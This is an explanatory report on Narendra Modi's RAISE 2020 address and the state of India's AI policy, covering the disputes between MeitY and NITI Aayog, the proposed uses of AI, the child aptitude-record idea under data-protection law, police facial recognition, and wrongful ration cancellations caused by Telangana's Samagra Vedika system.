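# Narendra Modi's address at the RAISE 2020 summit on responsible AI

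## What was RAISE 2020, and where did India's AI policy stand when Modi spoke?

On 5 October 2020 Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, opened an online summit on artificial intelligence (AI) called RAISE 2020, short for "Responsible AI for Social Empowerment". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, organised it. In his short address, officially published as *Text of PM’s address at the inauguration* (Embassy of India, Cairo, 2020), Modi said that India should become a global hub for AI. He suggested uses for the technology in schools, farming, health care and city services, and said that public trust depended on transparency and accountability. He also mentioned a National Programme on AI and an "Action Roadmap for Responsible AI", neither of which the government had yet produced. He expected the summit's discussions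 to help create the roadmap.

### An online summit in the first year of the pandemic

MeitY first planned RAISE 2020 as a three-day meeting in New Delhi from 10 to 12 April. The government's National e-Governance Division announced it in February 2020 and called it India's first government AI summit (NeGD, 2020). India went into lockdown in late March. *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit* (Embassy of India, Cairo, 2020), a press release dated 24 September, describes the event as a five-day "Mega Virtual Summit" from 5 to 9 October.

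The published agenda (Government of India, 2020) allotted 42 minutes to the opening session. Amitabh Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive, had three minutes to welcome the audience, and a two-minute film about the summit followed. The next four speakers had five minutes each: Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM; Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries; Raj Reddy, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; and Ravi Shankar Prasad, the minister for electronics and IT, communications, and law. Modi had 15 minutes, starting at 7:25 p.m. Ajay Sawhney, MeitY's senior civil servant, closed with a vote of thanks.

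The speakers before Modi spoke mostly about what India could gain from AI. According to SMEStreet's *RAISE 2020 Global Summit on AI Inaugurated By PM Modi* (2020), Ambani said the data of more than a billion Indians would make the country a leading AI power, and Krishna put the worldwide productivity gain from AI at 15.7 trillion US dollars by 2030. Reddy talked about machine translation, personalised schooling and pandemic management.

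Attendance figures for the summit vary, mainly because they come from different days. Two days before the opening, domain-b's *RAISE 2020* (2020) reported just over 15,000 registrations. AffairsCloud's *PM Narendra Modi addresses RAISE 2020* (2020), an early account of the event, reported about 45,000 registrations from 133 countries, and SMEStreet reported more than 61,000 from 140 countries the day after Modi spoke. On the last day, India Education Diary's *India startups leading movement on AI innovations to create solutions* (2020) gave the highest figure, stating that more than 79,000 people from 147 countries "have participated", but it did not explain how they were counted. The earlier totals are all registrations, so this one may well be too, and it does not show how many people watched Modi.

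The organisers also ran a contest for AI start-ups, which they had launched in February alongside the original plan for the summit. The chosen companies presented their products at a pitch session on 6 October.

### A strategy without a budget

From 2018, both MeitY and NITI Aayog were making AI policy. MeitY is an ordinary ministry with a minister, a budget and schemes to run, while NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is an advisory body. According to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Finance (2026), the cabinet created NITI Aayog by resolution on 1 January 2015 as the government's "apex public policy think tank". It supports the Ministry of Planning, which the prime minister heads.

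In August 2017 the government formed a task force on AI and the economy. Its January 2018 report recommended an inter-ministerial National AI Mission to coordinate the state's work on AI, but the government spread the work more widely. In his budget speech for 2018–19 the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, told NITI Aayog to establish a national AI programme, and on 8 February 2018 a committee of the government's top civil servants asked it to write a national strategy as well. MeitY meanwhile set up four AI committees, which covered data and platforms; missions for key sectors; skills and research; and security, law and ethics. A ministerial reply of July 2018, which TaxTMI reproduces, lists these efforts but includes no explanation of how they were to be coordinated.

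NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper published in June 2018, carried the slogan "AI for All", meaning AI developed for broad social benefit as well as economic growth. It focused on five sectors: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. Kant wrote in the introduction that specifics such as execution and financial implications had been "consciously avoided" because the recommendations needed wider consultation first.

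It still made detailed proposals for institutions. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do fundamental research at leading universities. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), led and partly financed by industry, would turn that research into applications for the five sectors. A company with a majority of private-sector managers would choose which ICTAIs to fund. All the centres would share a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT. It also proposed a national marketplace for data and models.

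For safeguards, NITI Aayog recommended a data protection law, guidelines for each sector, and a consortium of ethics councils, one at each new research centre, to define good practice and monitor it. The councils would have had no authority over companies or government departments that used AI outside the centres, and they could not start work until the centres existed. NITI Aayog also described the role of another body, the Centre for Studies on Technological Sustainability, in two different ways in the same document. In the chapter on research, it studies pricing, market reach and competitiveness. In the closing list of government actions, it also deals with ethics, privacy and legal questions.

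The paper gives no total cost, but it gives ranges for individual centres: Rs 50 crore (a crore is ten million) to Rs 100 crore for a CORE, and Rs 200 crore to Rs 500 crore in seed money for an ICTAI over its first five years. NITI Aayog expected the whole package to need "a significant budgetary allocation".

### Two bodies and one programme

The first public sign of trouble came when plans for a national AI centre stalled. In January 2019 MeitY said it would set up the centre by July. In February Piyush Goyal, then finance minister, announced such a centre as the hub for a group of centres of excellence, with nine priority areas, but did not say who would carry out the plan. Alawadhi and Roychoudhury reported in *National artificial intelligence unit stuck for lack of anchor department* that the project had stalled by June because no department clearly owned it. By then NITI Aayog had circulated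 a cabinet note, the document ministers use to make a decision, asking for Rs 7,500 crore, just over US$1 billion at the time.

MeitY had a rival proposal, for Rs 400 crore, which covered a national AI portal, some applications, and trials in health and education. NITI Aayog wanted to build the institutions in its strategy: five COREs, twenty ICTAIs and AIRAWAT. Multiplying the paper's cost ranges by those numbers gives a total of Rs 4,250 crore to Rs 10,500 crore for the centres alone, some of it private money, so NITI Aayog's request was at least consistent with its strategy.

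In August 2019 MeitY officials complained at an inter-ministerial meeting that the two schemes overlapped, and asked the finance ministry to step in. A NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", Entrackr reported. The finance ministry sided with NITI Aayog, at least on funding. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, reported the clearance that September and described a "long-standing tiff" between the two bodies. The ministry cleared Rs 7,000 crore up to 2024–25, and an official quoted by Analytics India Magazine thought NITI Aayog would probably take the lead.

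The quarrel continued despite this, and later in 2019 the government appointed a four-member committee to divide the work. K. VijayRaghavan, the government's principal scientific adviser, chaired it. Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY’s Conflict Over AI Mission* lists the other members as the secretary of the science and technology department and, from the two bodies in dispute, the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the secretary of MeitY.

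Parliament heard little of this. In December 2019 two members of the lower house asked what had become of the strategy and its centre of excellence. The planning minister's reply, Lok Sabha's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), summarises the 2018 recommendations and adds that implementation details "are being finalised". When a member of the upper house asked the same questions, the answer of 17 September 2020, Rajya Sabha's *National strategy on artificial intelligence* (2020), repeated the earlier one almost word for word, except on progress. The minister now said that MeitY was steering a draft cabinet note on implementing the strategy, and that the note was "under examination". He described the COREs and ICTAIs as recommendations and reported none open.

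This was eighteen days before Modi's address, and it is the best evidence of where the National Programme stood when he spoke of it. MeitY had taken charge of the paperwork, and the cabinet had not approved a programme. Officials confirmed the division of labour to the press only after the summit. Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning* quotes them as saying that MeitY would run the scheme, that it was drafting a fresh proposal with a budget "close" to NITI Aayog's, and that a cabinet note would follow soon. It is unclear whether they meant the note already under examination in September or a replacement. Either way, the programme Modi described had no approved budget, and he named no ministry, sum or date for it.

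### How the organisers presented AI

In *AI*, a newspaper article published in the days before the opening, Prasad was more definite than the parliamentary answer, writing that his ministry would "soon" launch the National Programme. He listed some things that already existed, including the AI portal from MeitY's smaller plan and centres of excellence in four cities that had incubated 113 start-ups, but did not mention the larger institutions of the 2018 strategy.

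The article is also the fullest statement of the risks that Prasad, the minister responsible, saw in AI. He expected AI to destroy some jobs and create others, and pointed out that people had feared mass unemployment when India computerised, yet computing became a large employer. He did concede that a badly managed transition could widen social disparities. On privacy, he cited the Personal Data Protection Bill, which was still before Parliament, and promised a "strong response" to anyone who built a digital monopoly by misusing citizens' data. He wanted algorithms to be free of bias, and his examples of bias were face recognition that discriminates by race or ethnicity and social media that favours a political ideology. He also said that "rogue elements" abroad could use technology to disturb the peace in other countries, and cited the recent protests against India's citizenship law and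 the riots in Delhi as instances.

Prasad presented these as problems for countries to solve together and noted that India was a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). India had joined on 15 June 2020 with thirteen other countries and the European Union. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) committed them to support AI "consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms, and our shared democratic values", and they set up expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. GPAI's role was to provide guidance, and it did not fund national programmes. Membership gave India a public commitment to responsible AI four months before the summit, and NITI Aayog added draft principles in July.

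Embassy of India, Bogotá's *Virtual Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Social Empowerment (RAISE 2020)* (2020) lists five themes for the summit: responsible AI, data, collaboration, ecosystem development and "Empowering a Billion+". All but the first concern supply and reach. Kant's comment in the September press release had the same emphasis. He said India was "uniquely positioned to become the AI laboratory of the world" and that the summit should help create a "data-rich environment". NITI Aayog had already called India a "garage" for emerging economies in 2018, and an ideal test-bed, meaning that a system that worked at Indian scale and under Indian conditions could work in other developing countries. Neither Kant's comment nor the release discusses what protection people would need when AI is tested on that scale.

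The session titles on the agenda give a rough measure of how much of the summit dealt with safeguards. The agenda lists 45 sessions and fireside chats for the four days after the opening, excluding the closing ceremony. Four have titles squarely about safeguards: the role of regulation, explainable AI (systems whose decisions people can understand), "ethics-by-design", and consent to the use of personal data. A generous count would reach eleven, or about a quarter, by adding the sessions on education, research and data "for responsible AI", the ones on AI governance and on GPAI, and two fireside chats about responsible design and keeping humans at the centre. Most of the rest dealt with using AI in banking, farm supply chains, hospitals, classrooms, maps and city transport, or with the skills, data and infrastructure it would require. The state governments of Telangana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka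 each had a slot for their own projects.

Session titles are a crude measure, since a session on health care may include an hour on privacy, and one on consent may also cover innovation. At the consent session, Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, argued for strong consent frameworks so that innovation in AI could "truly bloom", according to India Education Diary.

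## What did Modi want AI to do for India?

### The argument from Aadhaar and UPI

In *We want India to become a global hub for Artificial Intelligence*, Modi (2020) first praised AI as "a tribute to human intellectual power". He said India had led the world in learning throughout its history and was now a powerhouse of the global IT services industry. He added that Indians had seen that technology "improves transparency and service delivery".

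Modi supported this last point with two public systems. Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, gives each resident a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, lets people send money between bank accounts instantly by phone. Modi credited them with bringing financial services and direct cash transfers to the poor, and said India's "digital readiness" had helped the government reach people quickly in the pandemic. He mentioned the plan to bring high-speed internet to every village, then stated his main aim: "Now, we want India to become a global hub for AI."

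Aadhaar and UPI show that India can build and run a digital system for more than a billion people, but they offer little evidence that it can do original AI research. In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog ranked India 19th in the world on a measure of the impact of its AI research, and reported from conversations with leading researchers that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious work in the field. Modi did not say whether a "hub" meant research, exports or simply widespread use, though his examples fit widespread use best.

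He listed five principles to guide the effort: teamwork, trust, collaboration, responsibility and inclusivity. He did not define them, and teamwork and collaboration are hard to tell apart. Inclusivity is closest to the 2018 slogan "AI for All", and it fits most of the uses he then proposed, which aimed to help people whom public services serve poorly.

### What happened to food rations in Jharkhand

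Researchers have tested the claim that Aadhaar improves services. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) examines the introduction of biometric checks for people collecting subsidised food in Jharkhand, an eastern state of about 33 million people. The economists combined a randomised experiment, in which chance decided which areas got the checks first, with natural experiments, which used policy changes that were not randomised. They found that corruption fell but legitimate recipients suffered substantial harm. Between 1.5 million and 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point during the rollout. These findings come from the paper's September 2021 revision; the first version came out eight months before the speech.

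Even the favourable half of this result is disputed. Banerjee (2026) writes in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* that other economists looked at the same data and concluded that the reform had brought "pain without gain". Banerjee, a computer scientist, thinks the best evidence for biometric checks in welfare comes from a randomised trial of smartcards in Andhra Pradesh that covered 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people. The cards reduced both delays and theft, but that programme began three years before Aadhaar existed and used a separate database.

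An identity check can stop one person from collecting another's ration, but a dealer can check the right person's fingerprint and still hand over less grain than he records.

The Jharkhand study is about food, while Modi's example was cash, but the evidence on cash payments is also weak. Banerjee cites the economist Reetika Khera, who traced one widely quoted estimate of the savings from Aadhaar-linked payments and found that it was based on confusing the total amount transferred with the amount of fraud prevented. A weaker version of Modi's general point still holds, though he mentioned only the benefits. Digital checks can reduce some kinds of theft, but people entitled to help can lose it when the checks fail.

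### Schools and courses

Modi devoted more of the speech to education than to any other field. India had just adopted the National Education Policy 2020, which made technology a major part of teaching. Modi said there would be online courses in regional languages and dialects, and he expected natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to help. He did not say how, but translating course material is an obvious use.

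He also described Responsible AI for Youth, a school programme the government had launched in April. More than 11,000 students had completed the basic course and were building their own projects. This was the only figure he gave for AI activity in India, and it is small for a country with around 250 million schoolchildren. The other education plans in the speech were not specifically about AI. A National Educational Technology Forum, which was "being formed", would set up a unit to improve digital infrastructure and content, and students would get virtual laboratories for practical work.

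The 2018 strategy covered classrooms in more detail. Many small village schools teach several grades in one room, and NITI Aayog thought software could judge each pupil's level and adapt the material to it. It warned that schools would first have to digitise their records of pupils, teachers and the curriculum. In a survey it cited, 83% of teachers used computers, mostly to show material or let students practise, but only 41% used technology to track student data.

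### Idle resources, farms, clinics and cities

After briefly mentioning the National Programme on AI, Modi put some "challenges" to his audience. He said that some places had idle resources while others had shortages, and asked whether AI could move resources to where they would be most useful. He gave no example, but the 2018 strategy has a good one. Elementary schools in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, had 174,000 teaching vacancies, while other schools there had 66,000 surplus teachers. NITI Aayog blamed uneven distribution and proposed software that would suggest transfers based on teachers' preferences and previous postings. On its own figures, though, moving every surplus teacher would still leave 108,000 posts empty, so the state would also have to hire.

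Modi also asked whether the government could deliver services to people's doorsteps "proactive[ly]", before people had to chase them. The strategy described a similar idea, which it called predictive service delivery. Officials would use data about citizens to anticipate their needs.

Modi gave one eleven-word sentence of the speech to agriculture and health care, two of the strategy's five priority sectors. He saw "a big role" for AI in both but did not describe it. The 2018 plans give some idea of what that role might have been.

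In health, the main problem was a shortage of specialists. India had more than a million new cancer cases a year and fewer than 500 expert cancer pathologists, the doctors who diagnose the disease from tissue samples. NITI Aayog planned a national collection of labelled pathology images, which developers could use to train software that would help general pathologists. It was also working with Microsoft and Forus Health, an Indian device maker, on a pilot to detect diabetic eye disease. Staff at eye camps in remote areas would take pictures with a portable scanner, and the software would give a result even without a reliable internet connection.

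In farming, the strategy described an app that Microsoft had built with ICRISAT, an international crop research institute. The app calculated the best date to sow and texted it to farmers, who needed only a basic phone. More than 3,000 farmers in two states took part in 2017, and yields rose by 10% to 30%, depending on the crop. The strategy does not mention a comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from good weather or from the fertiliser advice in the same messages. NITI Aayog was also working with IBM on a model to predict crop yields in ten poor districts from satellite images, soil tests and weather data.

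Modi was slightly more specific about cities, where he wanted AI to reduce traffic jams, improve sewage systems and help lay energy grids. For traffic, the 2018 paper proposed using cameras and sensors to adjust signal timings across a whole road network. It also recommended AI for policing, which Modi did not mention. It credited AI-powered safety systems with a 27% fall in crime in the city of Surat, which had a network of more than 600 surveillance cameras, but did not consider what else might have caused the fall.

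Modi mentioned his other goals for AI only briefly. He said it could strengthen disaster management and "even" solve climate change, though he did not explain how. He took up Raj Reddy's suggestion, made earlier in the session, to use AI to translate between India's languages. He asked the audience to think of simple ways AI could help disabled people, whom he called "Divyang sisters and brothers". He also wanted AI to make knowledge and skills easier to obtain.

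### A record of every child

The most detailed proposal in the speech, made just before the remarks on farming, was for a system to help young people find their "natural calling". "At times, the right person ends up at the wrong place," Modi said. To prevent this, he suggested that children observe themselves as they grow up, while their parents, teachers and friends also observe them and keep a record until the start of adulthood. The system would then produce "an analytic report on the aptitude of each child". He did not use the word AI in this passage, but since he was speaking at an AI summit, he probably meant an AI system.

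The aim is reasonable. Many children choose a subject or a trade with little advice, and a teacher with three grades in one room can easily miss what a quiet pupil is good at. Observations over many years might also be fairer than one examination. The reports would be much less worrying if families kept them and used them only to talk through choices.

But Modi did not say who would keep the reports, and he said "such human resource mapping" would also have lasting benefits "in governments and businesses". Perhaps he meant only that employers gain when people are in suitable jobs. If he meant that employers and officials would read the reports, a teacher's comment about a nine-year-old could affect a job application twelve years later.

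Consent is a problem even if nobody outside the school sees the record. A small child cannot meaningfully agree to a decade of observation, and a parent who agrees for her may want things she will not want at eighteen. Some of the observers would be her friends, who are also children.

Aptitude reports can also be wrong, because aptitude is hard to separate from opportunity. A girl who has never used a computer will show no talent for programming. If a report rates her poorly and her school therefore offers her no computer classes, she won't learn to program and the rating will seem correct.

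An existing project shows how this might happen. The government of Andhra Pradesh worked with Microsoft to predict which pupils would leave school early, using data on their gender, family circumstances, marks, schools and teachers. The system flagged about 19,500 children in one district for the 2018–19 school year. NITI Aayog described it with approval and suggested that the results could be used to steer students towards vocational courses. The purpose was to help children stay in education, and counselling a flagged child is probably worthwhile even if the prediction is wrong. Moving her to a vocational course because of her family's circumstances is much harder to justify. The strategy does not report how many of the flagged children would have dropped out.

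Aadhaar shows the risk that data collected for one purpose will be reused for another. In 2017 the identity authority suspended the telecoms company Airtel and its payments bank from making Aadhaar checks. Shop agents had taken customers' fingerprints to register SIM cards and used the same check to open bank accounts the customers had not asked for. Banerjee reports that cooking-gas subsidies worth about 1.9 billion rupees went into more than three million of these accounts. A lifelong record of aptitude would be at least as tempting to reuse, for admissions, recruitment or lending.

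Modi put his proposal as a question and gave it to no ministry, so it committed the government to nothing.

### What the law says about tracking children

India had no general data-protection law when Modi spoke, since the bill Prasad had cited was still pending. The Supreme Court had recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and the Information Technology Act of 2000 made companies liable if they were careless with sensitive data, such as health records and fingerprints. But that liability did not extend to government departments, and school reports did not count as sensitive data, so a state school could have started keeping aptitude records with few specific legal limits.

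Three years later, India's Parliament passed a general law, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, which defines a child as anyone under 18. Organisations must get verifiable consent from a parent before they process a child's data. They may not track children, monitor their behaviour, or process data in a way that is likely to harm a child's well-being. The observation Modi described would almost certainly count as behavioural monitoring once someone entered it into a digital system. The Act does not cover notes that parents keep for themselves at home.

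The government can make exceptions to the first two rules, and it has made a large one for schools. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) let educational institutions track and monitor children for the institutions' educational activities or for safety. The Press Information Bureau's government explainer *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) confirms that processing related to essential services such as education does not require parental consent. Another exception covers public services provided in a child's interest.

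A school could therefore argue that observing pupils to advise them on their studies is an educational activity, but it would struggle to argue the same about sending the results to employers. The ban on harmful processing still applies to schools, which gives parents some ground for objecting to a report that damages a child's prospects.

It is less clear whether the exception covers private companies. Shrivastava (2026) points out in *Consent Is Not Enough* that children are the main users of educational technology. But the exception is for an "institution of learning that imparts education", and a company that sells learning software may or may not be one.

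The Act protects people least against old mistakes in their records. People have a right to correct or erase data that an organisation processes with their consent, but that right may not cover records a school keeps on some other legal basis. State bodies, which would include government schools, do not have to erase data under these provisions. They must correct it only if they use it to make a decision that affects the person, and a school could claim that an aptitude report is only advice. A former pupil might then have no way to remove a bad assessment from the record.

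These protections and exceptions do not take effect until 13 May 2027, eighteen months after the government published the rules, according to Sharma (2026) in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*.

### What the press summary left out

The Prime Minister's Office's official press summary, *India to become global hub for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covers the speech in roughly the order Modi gave it and includes the online courses, the 11,000 students and the educational technology forum. It omits the whole passage on observing children, and with it the aptitude proposal. It also omits the questions about idle resources and doorstep services and the appeal to help disabled people.

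The summary also shortens Modi's list of sectors. He named agriculture and health care together, but the summary goes directly from agriculture to cities, as do the office's social media posts from that evening. Health care appears in the opening paragraph as one of the summit's themes. Its omission from the list may just be careless editing, since Modi said so little about health. Careless editing is a less likely reason for leaving out the aptitude proposal, which was one of the longest passages in the speech.

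## What did he say about trust, accountability and the dangers of AI?

Near the end of the speech, after listing uses for AI, Modi spent four sentences on its risks. He described trust in AI as "our collective responsibility", said that "Algorithm Transparency is key to establishing this Trust", and called accountability "equally important". He also said that "we must protect the world" from the weaponisation of AI by non-state actors (groups that do not act for a government, such as militants and criminals).

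Algorithmic transparency usually means telling people that an automated system is in use, how it works and why it reached a decision. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body answers for the decision, and that anyone it harms has a remedy. Modi defined neither term. He did not say who should receive the explanation, which matters because an auditor may need the source code, while a widow whose pension has stopped needs a letter telling her why. He also did not say whether the official, the department or the software company should answer for a mistake, or under what law. He called the responsibility "collective", which doesn't identify who would be accountable.

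Mukesh Ambani was a little more specific at the same session. According to The Hindu (2020), he said India urgently needed a regulatory framework for data, to protect a national resource and ensure privacy.

### The July draft

NITI Aayog had already worked on the questions that Modi left open. Its *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020) is a set of slides for an expert consultation on 21 July, eleven weeks before the speech. The think tank then invited public comments. It called the slides a draft and said they did not necessarily reflect its views.

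NITI Aayog described opacity as one problem. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, produces systems whose reasoning even their developers struggle to follow. Simpler models are easier to interpret but usually less accurate, so a hospital that wants software to diagnose cancer may have to give up some accuracy to get an explanation. NITI Aayog pointed out that opaque systems also make it hard to audit them, repair them and establish who is liable when they fail.

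In the draft, NITI Aayog also warned that a system can have high overall accuracy and still exclude citizens from services the state guarantees them. Suppose a million people receive a benefit and 20,000 of them are not entitled to it. If a system flags all 20,000, plus another 20,000 who are entitled, it is 98% accurate, but half the people it flags are entitled to the benefit.

Blame for such mistakes is often difficult to assign because different people collect the data, design the model and decide where to use it, and some systems continue to learn after they go into service. NITI Aayog thought this made it harder for people to get a remedy. It also thought developers who faced no consequences would have less reason to be careful.

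It proposed seven principles for AI in India:

- safety and reliability
- equality
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- privacy and security
- transparency
- accountability
- protection and reinforcement of positive human values

The five principles Modi listed earlier in the speech share only inclusivity with these. His list does not include transparency or accountability, though he stressed both later.

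NITI Aayog listed India's AI-specific rules or guidelines as "Not yet defined". It believed existing laws covered most of the likely harms but needed adapting. The Consumer Protection Act, for instance, deals with accountability in general, but India still needed a framework for deciding who was accountable for an AI system. NITI Aayog also accepted that a government body using AI for administrative decisions would have to explain how it made them.

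An appendix contains a checklist for developers, which includes setting up a way to handle complaints before building anything, comparing error rates between groups of people, and letting outside agencies examine the system. The checklist is more practical than anything in the speech, but developers would use it to assess their own work.

### Who was consulted, and what critics said

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, welcomed the draft as the first Indian policy paper on AI to refer to the constitution and fundamental rights, but its main worry was the state's use of AI. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon objected that NITI Aayog had not separated the users of a system from the people it affects. When police use facial recognition, for example, the user is an officer. He may understand why the software picked out a face, but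 that does not help the person he stops.

They thought explaining decisions was not enough, because an official has so much more power than the citizen. They wanted AI only to assist the person or body responsible for the final decision. They suggested a moratorium on uses that could do great harm and whose effects nobody could yet predict, including some in policing and the courts.

Mohandas and colleagues also thought NITI Aayog had neglected private companies that run systems for the state. They proposed contracts that would set out who was liable and how often audits took place, and state that the company might have to publish its source code if someone challenged the algorithm in court.

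SFLC.in, a digital-rights legal organisation, filed a request under the Right to Information Act to find out who had helped write the draft, because NITI Aayog had not published a list of the experts it consulted. SFLC.in's *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* describes two consultations, a workshop in December 2019 and the July meeting. The draft mentions only the second. A World Economic Forum centre facilitated both, which the World Economic Forum (2020) confirms. The speakers included a lawyer, an engineering professor and people from the consulting firm Accenture and the engineers' association IEEE. SFLC.in said that only two civil society organisations attended, the think tanks Observer Research Foundation and Vidhi Legal.

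Other groups could still comment, and NITI Aayog extended the deadline to 28 August, but they were responding to a finished draft. SFLC.in complained in its comments that the draft did not make clear what regulation would follow or what remedy a person harmed by an AI system would have. Modi did not answer either question in his speech.

### Non-state actors and the police

The newspapers were most interested in the warning about non-state actors. The Tribune (2020), carrying a report from the news agency PTI, put it in the first sentence, ahead of accountability. Despite its headline, ThePrint's *Want India to become global hub for AI, says PM Modi* (2020) also opens with responsible use and the danger from non-state actors. Modi presented transparency and accountability as conditions of trust and made the warning about weapons separately, but The Hindu reported that he wanted transparency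 and accountability to protect against weaponisation.

The Prime Minister's Office left accountability out of the prose of its official summary, which goes straight from Modi's remarks on transparency and trust to weaponisation. The omission was probably not an attempt to hide anything, because the office's tweet from that evening, reproduced under the summary, quotes the whole passage, including his mention of accountability.

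The warning was reasonable. India has a long history of attacks by militant groups, and Prasad had just written about "rogue elements" abroad. NITI Aayog's draft also covered malicious uses, including propaganda based on psychological profiles and attacks that corrupt a system's training data. Modi gave no examples, so it is unclear whether he meant armed drones, hacking or false news.

However, most of the uses he had just proposed were for governments, and he did not mention the most obvious danger in such projects, which is that a department makes a mistake or misuses its power. His remarks on transparency and accountability did not exempt the government, and a short opening address cannot cover everything. Still, the only people he named as a threat were outside the state, at a time when critics were objecting to police use of facial recognition.

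Facial recognition software converts features such as the distance between the eyes into a numerical template and compares it with others in a database. Marda (2020), in *From Protests to Chai, Facial Recognition is Creeping up on us*, described how Delhi police had used it to identify "habitual protestors". They had also used it at one of Modi's rallies, in December 2019, to keep out people who might shout slogans or hold up banners. The Delhi High Court had directed the police towards the technology in January 2018 for a different purpose, finding missing children. Marda reported that its accuracy was below 1% in August 2019 and that it had trouble telling boys from girls.

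Meanwhile, the home ministry's National Crime Records Bureau was inviting companies to build a national facial recognition system that would match pictures from crime scenes against police databases. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2020), a digital-rights group, put the budget at Rs 308 crore and the deadline for bids at 8 October, three days after Modi spoke and during the summit. NewsClick's *NCRB’s Facial Recognition System Will Lead to Discrimination and Surveillance* covered the group's objections that week.

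The group's main objection was legal. In its 2017 privacy judgment, the Supreme Court had held that the state can intrude on people's privacy only if the intrusion has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. No statute authorised the national system. Marda reports that when the group asked for the system's legal basis, the ministry cited a 2009 cabinet note, which is a procedural document, not a law.

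Internet Freedom Foundation's *IFF's Legal Notice to the NCRB on the Revised RFP* shows that the bureau made one substantial concession in June 2020, when its revised tender stated that the system would not connect to any CCTV camera. But the bureau also dropped the international technical standards that its first tender required, and replaced a list of the databases it would use with the vague phrase "dynamic police databases".

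That March, G. Kishan Reddy, a junior home minister, told Parliament that the national facial recognition system would not violate privacy. He was answering a question from a member of the upper house, recorded in Rajya Sabha's *Automated facial recognition system* (2020). Business Standard's *Govt approves facial recognition system for identification of bodies* (2020) reports him as saying that the system would use only police records, that only law enforcement agencies would have access, and that it would help identify criminals, missing children and dead bodies.

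The home minister, Amit Shah, made a stronger argument a week later, after deadly riots in Delhi. He told the upper house that police had identified 1,922 perpetrators from videos sent in by the public. According to SCC Online's *Misconceptions on CAA and NPR must end*, which reproduces the official press release, his position was that the government respected privacy, but privacy could not override the effort to bring rioters to justice. He said police had not used Aadhaar data and had followed the Supreme Court's guidelines.

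Shah did not say how many of the 1,922 matches were correct. Most people would accept that police should try to identify killers from video footage, but that does not justify using the software at a peaceful protest. The Federal's *Amit Shah says Delhi cops used facial recognition to pin 'rioters'* reports that police went well beyond criminal records and compared faces with pictures from voter cards and driving licences, which are held by millions of people who have never been suspected of a crime.

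Use of facial recognition has since grown. In ThePrint's *Facial recognition system part of safe city project for Delhi* (2025), a minister describes plans to run it on selected CCTV cameras in the capital. Police used it again at a student protest in July 2026 and said it had helped them identify more than 2,500 people with criminal backgrounds. Critics quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Facial Tech At Protest Sparks Privacy Row* objected, much as in 2020, that no clear legal framework governed it.

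### Samagra Vedika

The southern state of Telangana is a good test of what transparency and accountability would have meant in practice. NITI Aayog's draft listed the state's government among those looking to deploy AI, but did not name a system. By 2018 the state was using software called Samagra Vedika in most of its welfare schemes. The software combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident, which officials use to check whether a family qualifies for help.

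The difficult part is working out which records belong to the same person, because clerks spell names and write addresses differently. Amnesty International (2024) explains the general method, called entity resolution. The software first cleans the records and sets aside pairs that obviously don't match. It scores each remaining pair for similarity, based on details such as name, address and date of birth, and treats pairs that score above a threshold as one person. A lower threshold catches more people who are hiding a car or a house, but it also assigns more cars and houses to people who don't own them. A government that bought the system to save money has a reason to prefer a lower threshold.

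Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera, tells the story of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad. Officials cancelled her family's ration card in 2016 and took until 2021 to reject her application for a new one, because they said the family owned a car. The software had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She traced the real owner with help from a local charity. Officials admitted the mistake but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which the reporters found was also untrue.

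It is hard to say how common such mistakes were. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check more than 1.9 million cancelled cards in person. The News Minute reports that the judges said the state should have been more cautious. By July officials had processed 205,734 requests for a recheck and approved 15,471 (7.5%). The reporters treated this as a minimum rate of wrongful rejection and contrasted it with the state's claim that fewer than 5% of cases involved a wrongly matched house or vehicle.

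The two figures measure different things, though. People who knew they had a good case were more likely to ask for a recheck, so the rate among all the cancelled cards may be lower than 7.5%. But the recheck may also have missed eligible people who had died, moved or given up, and officials who trusted the software may have rejected valid requests again. Not every cancellation came from Samagra Vedika, since the state had used 17 criteria and some cases involved wrong Aadhaar entries. The recheck does show that more than 15,000 families who had lost their cards qualified for subsidised food.

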